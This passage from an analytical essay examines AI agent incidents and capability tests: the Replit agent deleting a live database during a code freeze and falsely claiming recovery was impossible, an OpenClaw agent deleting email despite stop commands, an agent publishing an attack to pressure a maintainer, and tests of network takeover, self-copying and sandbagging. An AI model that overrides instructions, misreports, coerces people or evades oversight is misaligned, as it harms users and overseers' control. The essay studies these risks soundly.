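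Vice blamed ChaosGPT's failure mainly on a lack of means, since it could tweet and search but could not collect weapons. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* said it lacked "both the intelligence and the means". The lack of intelligence probably mattered more. A capable person with a browser, a social media account and the ability to run code could earn money, rent computers or defraud people, and might build up other means from there. ChaosGPT's tools allowed a wide range of actions in principle, but it could carry out very few of them. Its goals had no time limit, but it could not pursue them competently over long periods.

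Two videos by the program's creator are weak evidence of what a determined user could have achieved, but users with ordinary goals had similar trouble. *Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2023) notes that Auto-GPT tended to get stuck in loops, especially on complex or ambiguous problems, and could not tell that it was stuck. The paper suggests adding a supervisor agent to detect this. *DANA* concludes that Auto-GPT was useful mainly for tasks slightly too tedious for a person but simple enough that it would not get stuck.

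An agent stuck in a loop also cost its user money. OpenAI charged at least 3 cents per 1,000 input tokens and 6 cents per 1,000 output tokens for GPT-4. A step with 4,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens would cost 15 cents, and a hundred wasted steps would cost 15 dollars. For most users, the bill was the worst harm a stuck agent could cause.

### The Replit database

Replit sells an AI agent that builds software from requests in plain language. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an application with it. The agent had direct access to the application's live database because Replit used the same database for testing and for real data. SaaStr says it had not expected this.

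Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing, and he repeated the instruction many times, including eleven times in capitals. After some of its database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. It then falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his post of 19 July reporting that Replit's rollback function had worked.

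Lemkin called the false statement a lie. The incident would be more than an accident if the agent had been trying to prevent him from recovering the data, but ignorance would explain the statement just as well, since the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, according to SaaStr. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin himself thought the agent might have made the answer up or might not have known the options.

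The agent's own explanations do not establish why it acted as it did, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour without having any reliable record of the cause. The agent wrote that it had panicked and had destroyed "months of work in seconds", although Lemkin had been using the service for little more than a week.

Poor planning helped cause the damage rather than limit it, since an agent that foresaw the result and took the freeze into account would have left the database alone. The damage was limited because earlier versions of the data survived the agent's commands and because the agent had a low range of action, with access to only one customer's project. SaaStr notes that the incident could have been far worse if the agent had been able to reach other customers' databases.

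None of Replit's remedies required an agent that planned better. The company separated test databases from live ones and restricted the agent to the test database by default. It also made data easier to restore, gave the agent access to the documentation on backups, and announced a mode in which users could discuss plans without letting the agent change anything. SaaStr doubted that this mode would enforce a code freeze. Lemkin had reason to agree, because on 20 July the agent broke another freeze within seconds of his complaining about the problem online.

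### The OpenClaw inbox

OpenClaw is a personal agent that can manage its user's email, calendar and travel. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, gave it access to her email. She asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that this had worked on a small "toy" inbox, but that on her real one the agent began deleting messages without asking.

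Yue attributed this to compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that when a long session fills the window, the software compresses the earlier text so that the agent can continue. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she said the process lost her original instruction, in a post that the blogger Simon Willison reproduces.

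Willison also describes a screenshot of Yue's attempts to stop the agent from her phone. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, she asked what it was doing, told it not to do that, and then twice told it to stop. The agent carried on, and one of its commands included a comment to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue ran to the Mac mini hosting the agent and stopped it there.

Accounts of the loss vary. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, puts it at hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page says only that the agent attempted to delete messages, while one speaker at a technology conference said Yue had lost her entire inbox. Yue's explanation, a lost instruction, could explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it carried on after four new messages. She had also removed every instruction she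 could find telling the agent to be proactive, and thought she might have missed one.

For a few minutes, then, Yue could not stop or correct an agent that was acting against her wishes. This was a very small loss of control, without any sign of power-seeking. The agent could run commands on the computer, but none of the commands it ran concerned Yue, the off switch or its own survival. Its underlying model almost certainly contained information about all three, since text about them is common, so the agent lacked planning that used this information. Yue's physical access to the machine was enough to end the incident because the agent had done nothing to prevent it.

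Auto-GPT also lost track of what it had already done, partly because its context window was small, and repeated steps. In 2023, the repeated step was often a search that the user paid for. Yue's agent also repeated a step after losing part of its context, but that step deleted email. The harm differed because the agents had different access.

Another OpenClaw agent came closer to acting against a particular person. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the widely used charting library Matplotlib, rejected code that the agent had submitted, and it responded by publishing an article attacking him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), Shambaugh describes this as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The Decoder reports that the agent's anonymous operator later apologised and said he had neither requested the article nor read it before it appeared. No one has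 independently confirmed his account. If it is accurate, the agent treated a person as an obstacle and tried to pressure him, which takes a broader plan than clearing an inbox. The plan was still crude, since a public attack gave Shambaugh good reason to investigate and expose it.

### Task lengths since 2023

If weak planning limits what an agent can do with its tools, the limit lasts only until planning improves. The most widely used measure of that improvement comes from METR, which tests AI systems' abilities. METR records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the time a person needs. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in that human time, at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. The 80% time horizon is defined the same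 way and is always shorter.

Since these lengths are in human working time, a system with a horizon of one hour might finish an hour-long task in five minutes.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
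| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Even if its value fell by 20 per cent, Claude Opus 4.5 would have a horizon of more than four hours. From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview, the horizon grew at least 270-fold, or about eight doublings in three years. METR's January figures implied that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months.

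METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the last figure in the table is a lower bound. In June 2026, it also described its results for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as not robust. The measurements therefore show that task lengths rose steeply until early 2026, but they provide little evidence about the pace since then.

A long 50% horizon is compatible with frequent mistakes on much shorter tasks. A simple version of METR's curve gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as:

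1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For an 80% chance of success, *t* = *h* × 0.25^(1/*β*). If *β* is 1, a value chosen only for illustration, a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 4 hours. For a 99% chance of success, the task would have to take a person less than 10 minutes. Extrapolating that far is risky, because failures on very short tasks may have different causes from failures on long ones. But the curve helps explain how an agent that can do a day's programming might also delete a database.

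How reliable an agent must be to be dangerous depends on whether it can try again after failing. If a system has a 50% chance of completing a harmful task, five independent attempts give it a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, provided nobody notices its failures. If people shut it down after one failure, its chance stays at 50%. The 50% horizon is therefore a better guide to danger when agents run in many copies or without supervision, while the 80% horizon, or a stricter one, is better when a single mistake would expose them.

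In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), technologist and writer Ramez Naam reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat, with the company's models still able to complete only short tasks reliably. This is compatible with METR's figures because METR's tasks have clear goals and a way to check the result, whereas real research often involves working out what to do and noticing when an approach has failed. Auto-GPT was weak at noticing such failures. If Naam is right, the horizon for messy work may be much shorter than the table suggests and may also be growing more slowly.

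Even so, the planning ability that ChaosGPT lacked has improved a great deal. GPT-4, a stronger model than the one The Decoder says ChaosGPT used, had a horizon of a few minutes. By early 2026, leading models could often complete programming tasks that take a skilled person more than a working day. This doesn't show that a present-day ChaosGPT would succeed, since destroying humanity would take far longer than these tasks and developers train models to refuse such orders. But ChaosGPT's failure in 2023 is poor evidence about agents with the same tools today.

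### Broad access with weak planners

The Replit agent and Yue's agent both caused accidental damage because they had broad access and too little foresight to use it safely. Limiting what they could do would have protected their users better than their weak planning did. Weak planning offered more protection against loss of control. ChaosGPT was explicitly ordered to seek power but could not carry out the order, and the other agents took no steps to keep their access or avoid shutdown.

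That protection is easy to lose without any change to an agent's tools. The operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh rotated it between several models from different providers. When an operator replaces a weak model with a stronger one in this way, the agent's accounts, passwords and permissions stay the same. The better planner then has access that someone granted when the agent could not do much with it, perhaps without anyone reviewing that access.

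In *Position*, Osogami (2025) proposes a rule that would account for this growth. Regulators would limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement, whatever model it uses and however much computing power went into it. He regards single actions as harmless in normal conditions and short sequences as low in risk, but thinks nobody can be sure that thousands or millions of optimised actions are safe. In the simplest version, an agent may take *T* actions in a row once sequences of up to *T* − 1 have proved very low in risk.

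The Replit deletion is a counterexample to the idea that single actions are harmless, since one command can erase a database. But Osogami is concerned with extinction and irreversible global catastrophe, and for those his claim is more plausible. A harder problem is that the limit may be based on experience with weaker systems. Auto-GPT might repeat the same search a hundred times, whereas a recent model might complete a day's work in a hundred actions. Auto-GPT's safe record would be weak evidence of the recent model's safety, so regulators would have to establish the limit again after each substantial improvement in planning.

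The safeguards that worked in these incidents depended on the agents not planning around them. Lemkin recovered his data because backups survived, and Yue stopped her agent because she could reach the computer. An agent that pursued its task against its user's wishes, and could plan a few steps further, would have reason to delete the backups first or start a copy of itself on another machine. Isolation from the internet is a stronger safeguard, but it has also failed against more capable agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test that was supposed to contain them.

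## Tests that need a chain of abilities

An agent trying to get around backups, monitoring and an off switch would have to do several things in turn, and failing at one could defeat the whole attempt. This is the clearest way the conjunctive view could be right. If every stage of a harmful task must succeed, a system that cannot manage one stage will fail, however well it does the others.

Each stage depends on some planning dimensions. Keeping a stolen copy of a model running for months requires competence over a long horizon, and passing a bank's identity check requires a world model that includes how banks verify their customers. A low level on one dimension therefore protects people when the system cannot avoid a stage that depends on that dimension.

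### Stages and retries

Suppose a task has five stages, and a system completes each with probability *p*, independently of the others. By the product rule, it completes the whole task with probability *p*⁵. If a system completes a task with probability *P* and makes *n* independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. The table uses invented values.

| Five-stage task | Chance of success |
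|---|---|
| Every stage at 0.6, one attempt | 8% |
| Every stage at 0.9, one attempt | 59% |
| Four stages at 0.9 and one at 0.1, one attempt | 7% |
| Four stages at 0.9 and one at 0, any number of attempts | 0% |
| Every stage at 0.6, ten attempts at the whole task | 55% |
| Every stage at 0.6, two independent routes through each stage | 42% |
| Every stage at 0.6, up to three tries at each stage | 72% |

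If the system can never complete one stage, it can never complete the chain. A stage that it completes 10 per cent of the time seems to protect almost as well on a single attempt, but ten attempts raise the chance of completing the whole chain from 7 to 49 per cent.

Moderate gains across all the stages also remove the protection quickly. Raising the chance of success at each stage from 0.6 to 0.9, a factor of 1.5, multiplies the chance of completing the whole task by more than 7. Longer chains change even more abruptly. With 32 stages, raising the success rate at each stage from 90 to 99 per cent raises the success rate for the whole task from 3 to 72 per cent.

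The chance of success also depends on where the system can try again. Three attempts at the whole five-stage task give a 22 per cent chance of success, while three attempts at each stage give 72 per cent, although both allow at most fifteen stage attempts in total. The second figure is higher because the agent can repeat a failed stage without losing its earlier progress.

Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the chance of success. A system that fails a stage because it lacks knowledge it needs will probably fail ten times in the same way. If it learns from its failures, later attempts will go better than the formula predicts.

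### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has built a test called "The Last Ones". It simulates a company network of about 20 machines, with vulnerabilities arranged into a 32-step attack from first exploration to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The model starts with access to the network and works without human help until it finishes or uses up its budget, normally 100 million tokens.

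In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished 3 of its 10 attempts, the first full completions by any model. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 also finished 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10.

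A small gain in reliability at each step could have produced the difference in average steps completed. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a run ended at the first failure, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps would imply a success rate of about 95 per cent per step, and Mythos Preview's average of 22 would imply about 98 per cent. Their chances of finishing would then be about 22 per cent and 46 per cent, but both models finished less often than that. Ten runs are too few to rule out bad luck, but the shortfall suggests that a few steps were much harder than the rest. The models could also retry steps, so a run that stopped making progress had usually reached a problem that retrying did not solve.

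When a model stalls partway through a test, the reason is often unclear. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the run whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. These two explanations would lead to different predictions about the next model.

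When Mythos Preview first failed another AISI test, "Cooling Tower", it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. The test concerns industrial control systems, so the failure was easy to misread in the same way, as a sign that the model was bad at attacking them. The newer version finished the test in 3 of 10 attempts.

Other developers' models soon completed the test too. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI was about to release. According to CAISI (2026), it reached step 17 on average and finished one attempt in ten. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two best results were 6 and 7 completions out of 10. Kimi K3's average was only one step above that of Opus 4.6, which had never finished, so a model's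 average may not reveal that it occasionally finishes.

These networks were easy targets because they had no defenders, the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had made sure that a route to full control existed. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

### A harder network with no planned route

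AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberate route through it. In December 2026, it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of the protected research systems in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026), AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the test to last much longer.

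One would expect a jump from no successes to all successes if a system improved slightly at every stage of a long chain, but also if it gained a single missing ability. AISI's description somewhat favours the second explanation, because the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks. The published results do not show which explanation is right.

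Retries were cheap as well. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 for a GPT-6.2 Astra run, so ten attempts at that price would cost under $2,000. An attacker could therefore afford to use a model that succeeded only one time in ten, as long as the attempts went unnoticed.

AISI meant the models to break into outward-facing machines first, but a configuration error let them reach the internal systems directly. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI acknowledging that the models in effect started inside the network, although without login details. The perfect scores therefore apply to a shorter task than AISI designed.

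The network also had no security team to investigate alerts and respond, only automated protection on its machines. The need to evade such a team may still protect well-run organisations. In September 2026, the security company Irregular tested the models on separate skills. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100 per cent for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52 per cent for evasion, against Sol's 51. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating Zero Energy as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

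In all these tests, researchers told the models to attack, and they switched off the Astra models' safeguards. The results are therefore most directly relevant to misuse. They also matter for loss of control, because an agent trying to escape its operators' computers might need the same skills.

### Component tests for self-copying

A system that could copy itself across the internet would be much harder to shut down. AISI's *RepliBench*, published in 2025, divides this kind of copying into four abilities. The system must obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), acquire money or computing power, install itself on new machines, and keep those copies running and out of human control. AISI tested parts of these abilities separately, using twenty families of tasks, but did not test the whole sequence.

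The best of seven leading models passed 15 of the 20 task families, and 9 when AISI used only the hardest versions. The models were good at renting computers from cloud providers and handling cryptocurrency, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They failed completely at the identity checks that banks and similar businesses require. They also struggled to get model weights past realistic security and to set up copies that would keep running.

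The standard for a pass was lenient, because a model needed only to score above 50 per cent when given ten attempts at a task. If the attempts are independent, a model reaches 50 per cent with only a 6.7 per cent chance of success on each one. At that rate, a system that had to get through four stages, with one try at each, would succeed about once in 50,000 times. A model could therefore pass three-quarters of the families and still be almost unable to complete the sequence at the first attempt.

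The scores still rose steeply. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 gives results for 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 per cent. As before, models did best at the stages of obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. AISI's blog announced no newer scores up to late October 2026, so the public figures predate the models that completed the network tests.

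The weak stages gave less protection if a system could avoid them. An agent that failed an identity check could use cryptocurrency where sellers accept it, or find a person willing to open an account. An open-weight model would not have to steal its weights, because anyone can download them. An agent that used a model through its developer's paid service could copy only the surrounding software and keep buying access, although the developer could then cut it off. Staying running is harder to avoid, because every route to lasting independence requires it.

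The tests also simplify the real task. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could copy itself in the real world, or that it would try without being told to.

### Whether abilities rise together

A missing ability protects for longer if the other abilities can improve without it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined how closely models' performance on one benchmark (a standard test) is related to their performance on others. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation across 17 benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs from the same category and still 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

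One way to summarise the same data is to find the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, this sum accounts for about half the variation, and all its weights are positive. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and found that all 28 pairs of 8 benchmarks were positively correlated.

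Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. This is a serious problem when comparing two models released in the same month. It matters less for estimating how long a gap will last, because the gap closes if each generation improves at everything.

A model can have a persistent weakness even when abilities are correlated. Two abilities can improve together while one stays far below the other, as happened with the early and late stages of self-copying. The general component leaves half of the variation unexplained, so models can still have distinct strengths. Irregular's evasion scores were nearly the same for two models that differed greatly in other areas. Abilities that developers train for and can test automatically may also improve sooner than those they neglect.

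We should usually expect most stages in a chain to improve together, with one or two lagging. The whole task becomes possible only when the lagging stages are good enough.

### Arguing from a missing ability to safety

Developers use this reasoning when they argue that a system is safe because it cannot do something. The formal version, called an inability argument, can form part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks. The developer describes how the system could cause serious harm, designs tasks as proxies for the abilities each type of harm would require, specifies how to run the tests, and then shows that the system fails them.

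The conclusion follows only if every plausible route to the harm requires the missing ability. RepliBench claims only that, if self-copying works as it describes, a model that fails some of its tasks probably cannot copy itself. The argument does not cover routes that the paper did not consider.

The test task must also be no harder than its real counterpart. The tests' simplicity helps here, because a model that cannot take over an undefended network is unlikely to take over a defended one. But it also makes success hard to interpret, so these tests are better at supporting a claim of safety than at proving danger.

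Developers must then show that the system failed because it could not do the task, not because the test limited it. AISI found that better software around one model raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. Larger token budgets also raised scores, particularly for recent models. In the RepliBench tests, some models falsely reported finishing work they had not started, and others refused after detecting that they were in a simulation. A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. By December 2025, AISI had confirmed that models could sandbag subtly when told to, but had not caught one doing so unprompted during a test.

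Finally, the argument must stay true for as long as people rely on it. Mythos Preview went from 3 completions to 6 between versions. The problem is worst for open-weight models, since users can remove their safeguards and developers cannot recall them. A missing ability may be the main protection such a model offers, and users can keep improving the tools it works with after release.

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 is an example of the argument no longer working. Under the company's safety policy, a model reaches the "Critical" level of cyber capability if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. Each condition combines several abilities,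 so a model can fail a condition by lacking one ability. But because either condition is enough, an argument that the model is below the threshold has to show that it fails both.

In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. Irregular had found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its tests that month, a result that on its own could have supported the opposite conclusion. AISI's results on Zero Energy later supported OpenAI's classification. The two sets of tests used different targets, and "hardened" has no fixed meaning, so reasonable tests can give different results on whether a model has an ability.

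Once the ability is present, a developer has to argue that safeguards will contain it or that the system will not use it harmfully. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability and that later ones would need other arguments as models crossed dangerous thresholds. Those arguments are harder to support with tests. In a correction to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its published safety assessment of the model, OpenAI acknowledged that finding no failures in its tests of the model's conduct did not establish that the model would behave reliably in other settings.

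## Trading programs that did damage in minutes

A program's lack of an ability prevents only the harm that requires that ability, and some harm requires almost no planning. On 6 May 2010 and 1 August 2012, simple trading programs disrupted the US stock market within minutes. None could predict the effects of its own orders or seek power. Both incidents were accidents rather than losses of control, and they caused far more financial damage than the assistants that deleted databases and emails.

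### The Flash Crash of 2010

The Flash Crash began with the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Share prices had already been falling that day because of bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 pm, a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth over $4 billion, as protection against a further fall in the shares it held.

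The program followed one rule: it aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded across the whole market in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. It sold the first 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size, the company had used a mixture of manual and automated trading that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

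High-frequency traders, who use programs to buy and sell within fractions of a second and try not to hold much at any moment, bought many of the contracts at first but soon began selling them. With few other buyers, they mostly sold to each other, which the regulators' report calls a "hot-potato" effect in a passage reproduced by Mother Jones (2010). These trades increased the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though no more investors wanted to buy.

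A simple model shows how strong this feedback could be. Let *B* be the number of contracts that other traders would exchange each minute anyway, and suppose each contract the program sells leads to *k* trades, including the sale itself and any resales. If the market trades *V* contracts in one minute, it trades *B* + 0.09*kV* in the next. Volume settles at about 1.8 times *B* if *k* is 5, and at ten times *B* if *k* is 10. If *k* exceeds about 11, volume keeps growing until the program has nothing left to sell. These values of *k* are invented, but the model shows that a rule that is harmless in a calm market can become unstable when other programs react to it.

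The price of the E-Mini fell by more than 5 per cent in the four and a half minutes before 2:45:27. A second later, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and kept selling until about 2:51, so it sold more than half of its total while the price was rising.

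By then the disruption had spread to individual shares. Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, describes how traders who profit from price differences between markets spread the disruption from one market to another within minutes. Many firms' programs stopped trading when prices moved too fast, which left some shares with almost no genuine offers to buy or sell. A few sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of moments before. Most prices had returned to normal by 3 pm.

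The fund company, which press reports identified as Waddell & Reed, denied that its trades had been disruptive. Its statement, quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, said that the market normally absorbed trades of that size easily and that the E-Mini had risen during its sale. The rise is weak evidence that the trades were not disruptive, since the program was still selling during the recovery. But the recovery suggests that the program could not have caused the crash alone, because it followed the same rule during both the crash and the recovery.

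Chilton also thought there was no single culprit. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the E-Mini market that day by placing large orders he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year, but how much he contributed to the crash remains disputed. None of these accounts requires the programs to have malfunctioned. Opalesque quotes another CFTC commissioner, Scott O'Malia, as saying that the algorithms "operated as programmed".

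### Knight Capital in 2012

A malfunction caused the losses at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares. The SEC's account, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), comes from a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. SMARS still contained the code for Power Peg, a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped once it filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to another part of SMARS and did not check whether Power Peg still worked.

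In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for SMARS that reused the setting that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician copied it to seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the last one. Knight did not require anyone to check the work, and nobody noticed. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with the reused setting activated Power Peg on the eighth server. The server had no working count of the shares it had traded, so it kept sending new orders for purchases and sales that Knight had already completed.

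SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 per second. The trades involved more than 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the companies, the share price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so other investors also traded at the wrong prices.

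Knight had several chances to limit the damage. Between 8:01 am and 9:30 am, when the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped SMARS from trading when the account exceeded that limit. Senior staff saw the positions growing but could not quickly tell where they came from. In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

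### Speed, volume and connections

| Dimension | The fund's selling program | Knight's faulty router |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | The next minute | The next order |
| Search effort | None; a formula set the pace | None; it followed fixed instructions |
| Breadth of world model | Recent trading volume | The customer's order, without a count of completed trades |
| Range of action | Selling one type of contract | Sending orders to buy and sell shares |

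Neither program had any model of people or of its own situation. Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning probably excludes both programs, since neither chose between actions by predicting their results. With search effort at 0, their scores are 0 under the minimum and the geometric mean, and close to 0 under the average. The conjunctive view would therefore be badly wrong if it covered accidents. But the incidents don't support the compensatory view either, because no planning dimension was high enough to make up for the others.

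The harm came from speed, volume and connections to other systems. A clerk making Knight's mistake by telephone might have placed a few dozen wrong orders in 45 minutes. The same error would have mattered much less if Knight had had access to $2 million instead of billions. In the Flash Crash, connections mattered most. High-frequency traders' programs increased the trading volume that set the fund's selling rate, and other traders carried the disruption into the stock market.

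Speed and volume could arguably be counted under range of action. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale, for example, Knight's router would score well above its place in the table. Counting them this way would make the incidents look more compensatory, since one high level would have outweighed three very low ones. It would also hide the practical difference between giving a program new kinds of action, which lets it carry out new plans, and letting it send a thousand times as many orders, which only multiplies the effect of what it already does.

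Better planning would probably have reduced the damage in both cases. If the fund's program had predicted its effect on the price, it could have slowed down, as the company's earlier sale did. A router that kept track of its own trades would have stopped after filling the 212 orders.

### Containing harm without power-seeking

Neither program did anything to keep trading when people or safeguards intervened. The fund's program stopped when it had sold its 75,000 contracts, and a five-second pause was enough to interrupt the fall. Knight's router caused damage for 45 minutes because staff did not understand the fault and had no procedure for when to disconnect a failing system. The router did not hide its trades, move to another server or protect its positions. Knight's systems had reported the fault before trading began.

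This fits Carlsmith's claim that systems which do not seek power are limited by the power they already have and do not resist when people intervene. He therefore finds it hard to see why people would fail to "notice, contain, and correct" the problem before it threatened humanity's existence.

His second point held in both incidents, but the first needs some qualification. Knight's router had access to far more money than anyone at the firm intended, because no automatic limit applied to the firm as a whole. Its unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit on the account that received them. In the Flash Crash, the fund's program had the power to sell 75,000 contracts, but other programs caused most of the extreme share prices. A system's existing power can be hard to know in advance when it depends on how other systems react.

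People also need time to stop a program, even one that doesn't resist. Knight lost an average of about $10 million per minute, so at a constant rate, halving its response time would have halved the loss. Delay matters much more when harm spreads by itself. If the damage doubled every minute, stopping it after 10 minutes instead of 20 would reduce the total by a factor of about 1,000. If the damage could keep spreading without the program that started it, switching off that program wouldn't stop it.

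Carlsmith notes that pathogens and computer viruses are closer to his worry than nuclear contamination is, because they replicate, although they lack the agency and intelligence he has in mind. They are also the hardest cases for his claim about containment. Exchanges could cancel trades after the Flash Crash, but nobody can undo the release of a pathogen. An automated system that controlled nuclear missiles could also do irreversible harm with a single mistaken command, even if it did not seek power.

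Such a system would still be limited by its existing power, as Carlsmith says, but that power would already be enough for a catastrophe. His claim is strongest where people keep fast automated systems from taking irreversible actions. Elsewhere, a system that doesn't seek power would not oppose people's efforts to stop it, but they may still not have enough time to respond. The two trading incidents are limited evidence of how people would cope with harm on an existential scale, because exchanges could pause the markets involved and the losses were mainly financial.

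### Circuit breakers and AI trading agents

Two weeks after the Flash Crash, SEC chairman Mary Schapiro told Congress that regulators were working with exchanges to pause trading in any share whose price moved too far. The first version paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. From 2013, exchanges replaced these pauses with price bands that block trades too far from a share's recent average price. The SEC also reduced how far the S&P 500 must fall to pause trading across the whole stock market.

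In November 2010, the SEC adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers to block erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset financial limits. Knight failed to follow the rule and paid $12 million to settle the case, which SEC (2013) describes as the rule's first enforcement. Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after mistakenly trading on test data. It corrected that fault without asking whether other programs could send erroneous orders.

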